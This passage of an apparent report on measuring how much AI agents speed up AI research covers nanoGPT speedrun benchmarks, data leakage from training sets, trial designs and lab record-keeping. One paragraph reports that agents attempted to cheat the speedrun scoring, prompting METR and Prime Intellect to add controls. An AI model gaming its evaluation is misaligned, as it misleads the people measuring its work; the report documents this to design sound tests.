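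Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, repeated the exercise with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726 over 8.7 days, a 1.21× gain in steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. The saving in FLOP may differ because some optimisers do more computation per step. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Opus held the record in May, so agents may also have contributed to the later human record.

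Fable 5's gain is much larger than the 1.5 per cent in METR's test, partly because the starting points differed. METR's agents began with a recipe that people had already improved dozens of times, while Prime Intellect's began with a simpler one and could rediscover known improvements. On *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3 per cent of human progress and used most of their compute to tune settings. Prime Intellect reports that these agents had about 2.7 days to match five months of human work.

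Starting from an old recipe also creates a serious problem, because the model's training data may include later improvements. METR first started from a November 2024 record and found that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name later ones. During one run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. METR discarded those runs as evidence and moved the start to March 2026, after which no model it tested could name any later records. In the four-condition trial, this kind of leak would inflate the results of teams with research help, and their advantage would shrink on problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training data ended.

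A benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the speedrun's improvements offers another check. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from successive records. The agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the next, either unaided or with a hint in the form of pseudocode, a description or a short paper. Its score is the fraction of the speed-up it recovers:

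(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new time).

If the old record took 300 seconds, the new one took 270 and the agent's version takes 285, the agent has recovered half the time saved and scores 0.5. The agents of 2025, built on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, struggled even with detailed hints. With a stronger model, the hints could help detect leaks. If it does equally well without them, it may already know the trick, or it may have worked it out.

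Agents may also exploit the scoring. After seeing attempts to cheat, METR took control of the timer, checked that each model started untrained, and calculated the loss itself. Prime Intellect required eight runs with fixed random seeds and set the pass mark slightly below the official target, so an agent would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

The speedrun can test research help but not training on model outputs, because every entry uses the same text. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) comes closer to what the data conditions require. Its agents select data to improve existing models, using at most 15 million training tokens in each of five rounds, and the final tests are never present in their environment. But the agents can download material from Hugging Face, which hosts much model-written text, so their gains may come from both research help and training on model outputs. Organisers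 could separate the two by giving some agents a data pool without model-written text.

### Why small results may not carry over

The speedrun's model has just 124 million parameters, so innovations that help only at larger scales would look useless there, and some tricks that win the contest may fail elsewhere. METR notes, however, that Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, later helped to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

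Chen and colleagues tested whether findings from ten-minute training runs would hold in a longer one. They let an agent select, combine and modify the findings, then trained the resulting model for an hour. Its loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for a reference model trained with the same compute. This is encouraging, but the agent could adapt the findings before the longer run, and the largest frontier models take hundreds of millions of times more compute than an hour on one chip.

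Small contests could overstate or understate how much access contributes. Experiments at this scale need little compute, so faster coding may help more than it would in a laboratory that is short of chips. Training on a teacher model's outputs may help less than it would at larger scale, because very small models can learn less from them. Repeating the trial at two or three sizes could show whether the effects change.

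### Older and newer models

Repeating the trial with models of different ages would show how the effect of access grows with ability. The organisers would randomly assign a model from one of several generations to each team with access, and give all of these teams the same inference budget. They could then plot the logarithm of the effect against the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If one model multiplied the efficiency gain by 1.2 and another, scoring ten points higher, multiplied it by 1.8, each extra point would raise that multiplier by about 4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of how much extra capability helps, because existing studies mostly compare using AI with not using it.

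Prime Intellect's results give an early indication for agents working alone. The table shows how many steps each agent saved in its first 24 hours. Both models in each row used the same agent software.

| Developer | Older model | Steps saved | Newer model | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 110 | Opus 5 | 245 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 56 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 | 50 | Kimi K3 | 155 |

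In each pair, the newer model saved more than twice as many steps. The final results would be a less fair comparison because Prime Intellect continued only the promising runs, so Fable 5 ran for more than eight days and GPT-5.5 for about one.

Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 48 steps. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is large enough to distinguish from this variation. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart, and telling them apart reliably would take about 30 runs of each. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and kept the best one.

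Newer models are usually trained on more recent research, so they may do better because their training data covers more techniques. This is the main weakness of comparing model generations. To test for it, the organisers could include a small model with recent training data. If it did nearly as well as a large model of the same age, the recent data would probably explain much of the improvement. The organisers could also check whether the newer models kept their advantage on problems with no published solution.

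The agent system a model runs in can matter as much as the model. With one system, GPT-6 Astra found a recipe that reached the standard set by Chen and colleagues after 160 million tokens. With another, its best recipe needed 311 million, compared with 399 million for the starting recipe. A trial should therefore test each model generation with more than one system, because an unsuitable system could make a better model look worse.

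### Records inside a laboratory

A laboratory cannot repeat a frontier training run dozens of times, but it can record what went into each one. It could label every document in the training data by who or what wrote it, whether a model rewrote or selected it, and which model that was. Documents from the web would often need the label "unknown". The laboratory could then retrain small models without the model-written text and measure how much more compute they needed to reach the same performance.

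For each teacher, the laboratory could record the compute used to train it, the compute used to generate outputs (including the rejected ones) and the number of students. Readers could then calculate the gain with or without the teacher's compute, instead of relying on the laboratory's choice of which figure to report.

For each accepted change to the training recipe, the log needs to show whether a person or a model proposed it, who implemented it, how many attempts failed, how much compute it saved and where the idea came from. METR classified 77 speedrun records, which together gave a 31× speed-up, by the origin of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0 and new inventions a factor of 1.6. A log that named only the person or agent who submitted each change would miss most of this outside help.

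The laboratory should make these notes while the work is going on. METR used an AI model to estimate, from the code and discussions, how long each speedrun record had taken. The estimate for one record was about 7 hours, but its contributor said it had taken 40, with much of that time spent reading and experimenting.

Finally, the laboratory could record how much compute it uses for experiments, final training runs and inference for research. It would need to record separately any inference that generates training data, or it would count distillation as research help.

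A company that labels its own work may want to appear highly automated to investors, or less so to regulators. Outside reviewers could relabel a random sample without seeing the company's labels. If the company's labels were biased, most of the disagreements would be in the same direction. Reviewers could also check whether the compute entries add up to the total in the chips' usage logs.

### The data that companies could publish

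Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish or researchers to collect. They think the most important gaps are the growth of efficiency inside laboratories, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and direct measures of models' contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. The table gives their full list and what was public in mid-September 2026.

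| Requested data | Public in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates |
| Research staff and engineers, by seniority | Estimates of total staff, growing 2–3× a year |
| Experiment compute, by area and over time | Estimates for OpenAI in 2024, some Chinese companies and Olmo 3 |
| Inference compute, by area and over time | Almost nothing on its share of research spending |
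| Total yearly research spending, with a price index | Estimates of compute spending at several companies, but no series over time |
| Trials that vary teams' labour and compute at random | One inconclusive estimate from relative prices |
| How far extra inference can replace a more capable model | Dated estimates from two separate studies |
| A randomised trial of extra AI capability | Staff surveys and counts of code |
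| AI performance on real training problems, with returns to spending on agents, people and both together | Benchmark results and the nanoGPT tests |
| Interviews with staff about AI's research weaknesses | A discussion in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card and some academic studies |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | An estimate that assumes the same gain at every scale |
| Ability against compute over a wide range, updated past 2024 | A roughly steady relationship in existing data |
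| Compute used in post-training | Very little |
| Spending on data | Very little |
| AI companies' revenue over time | Infrequent estimates |
| AI use by task, linked to firms' output | Surveys, in which most executives report no effect so far |
| How companies' financing costs respond to better models | No credible estimate |

Instead of running the trial of labour and compute, a company could, at little cost, ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would show whether managers expect chip shortages to limit the benefit of more researchers.

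Also in September, Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research. This partly meets the request for direct measures of models' contribution, but it describes who does the work and doesn't measure how many of the resulting advances came from AI.

The list does not include the origin of training tokens or the compute used for teacher models. Cunningham and colleagues designed it to study whether AI progress could accelerate by itself. Spending on data would reveal little about distillation, because a company can generate text with a model it already owns. Even if a company published everything on the list, outsiders could not tell how much of its efficiency gain came from training on other models' outputs.
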